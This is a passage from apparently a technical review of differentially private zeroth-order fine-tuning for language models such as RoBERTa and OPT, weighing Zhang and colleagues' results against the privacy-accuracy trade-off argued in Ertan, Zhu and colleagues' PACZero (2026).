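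Zhang and colleagues report only a slight drop in performance in experiments with RoBERTa and OPT, even for large models. But as the 2024 paper notes, zeroth-order training can do poorly on some tasks even without privacy. Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACZero*, write that every published private zeroth-order method still has the harsh trade-off between privacy and accuracy found in DP-SGD. They propose a rival method that uses a different definition of privacy, so they have a reason to stress this weakness. Still, they attribute the trade-off to worst-case sensitivity and the many training steps, not to d.
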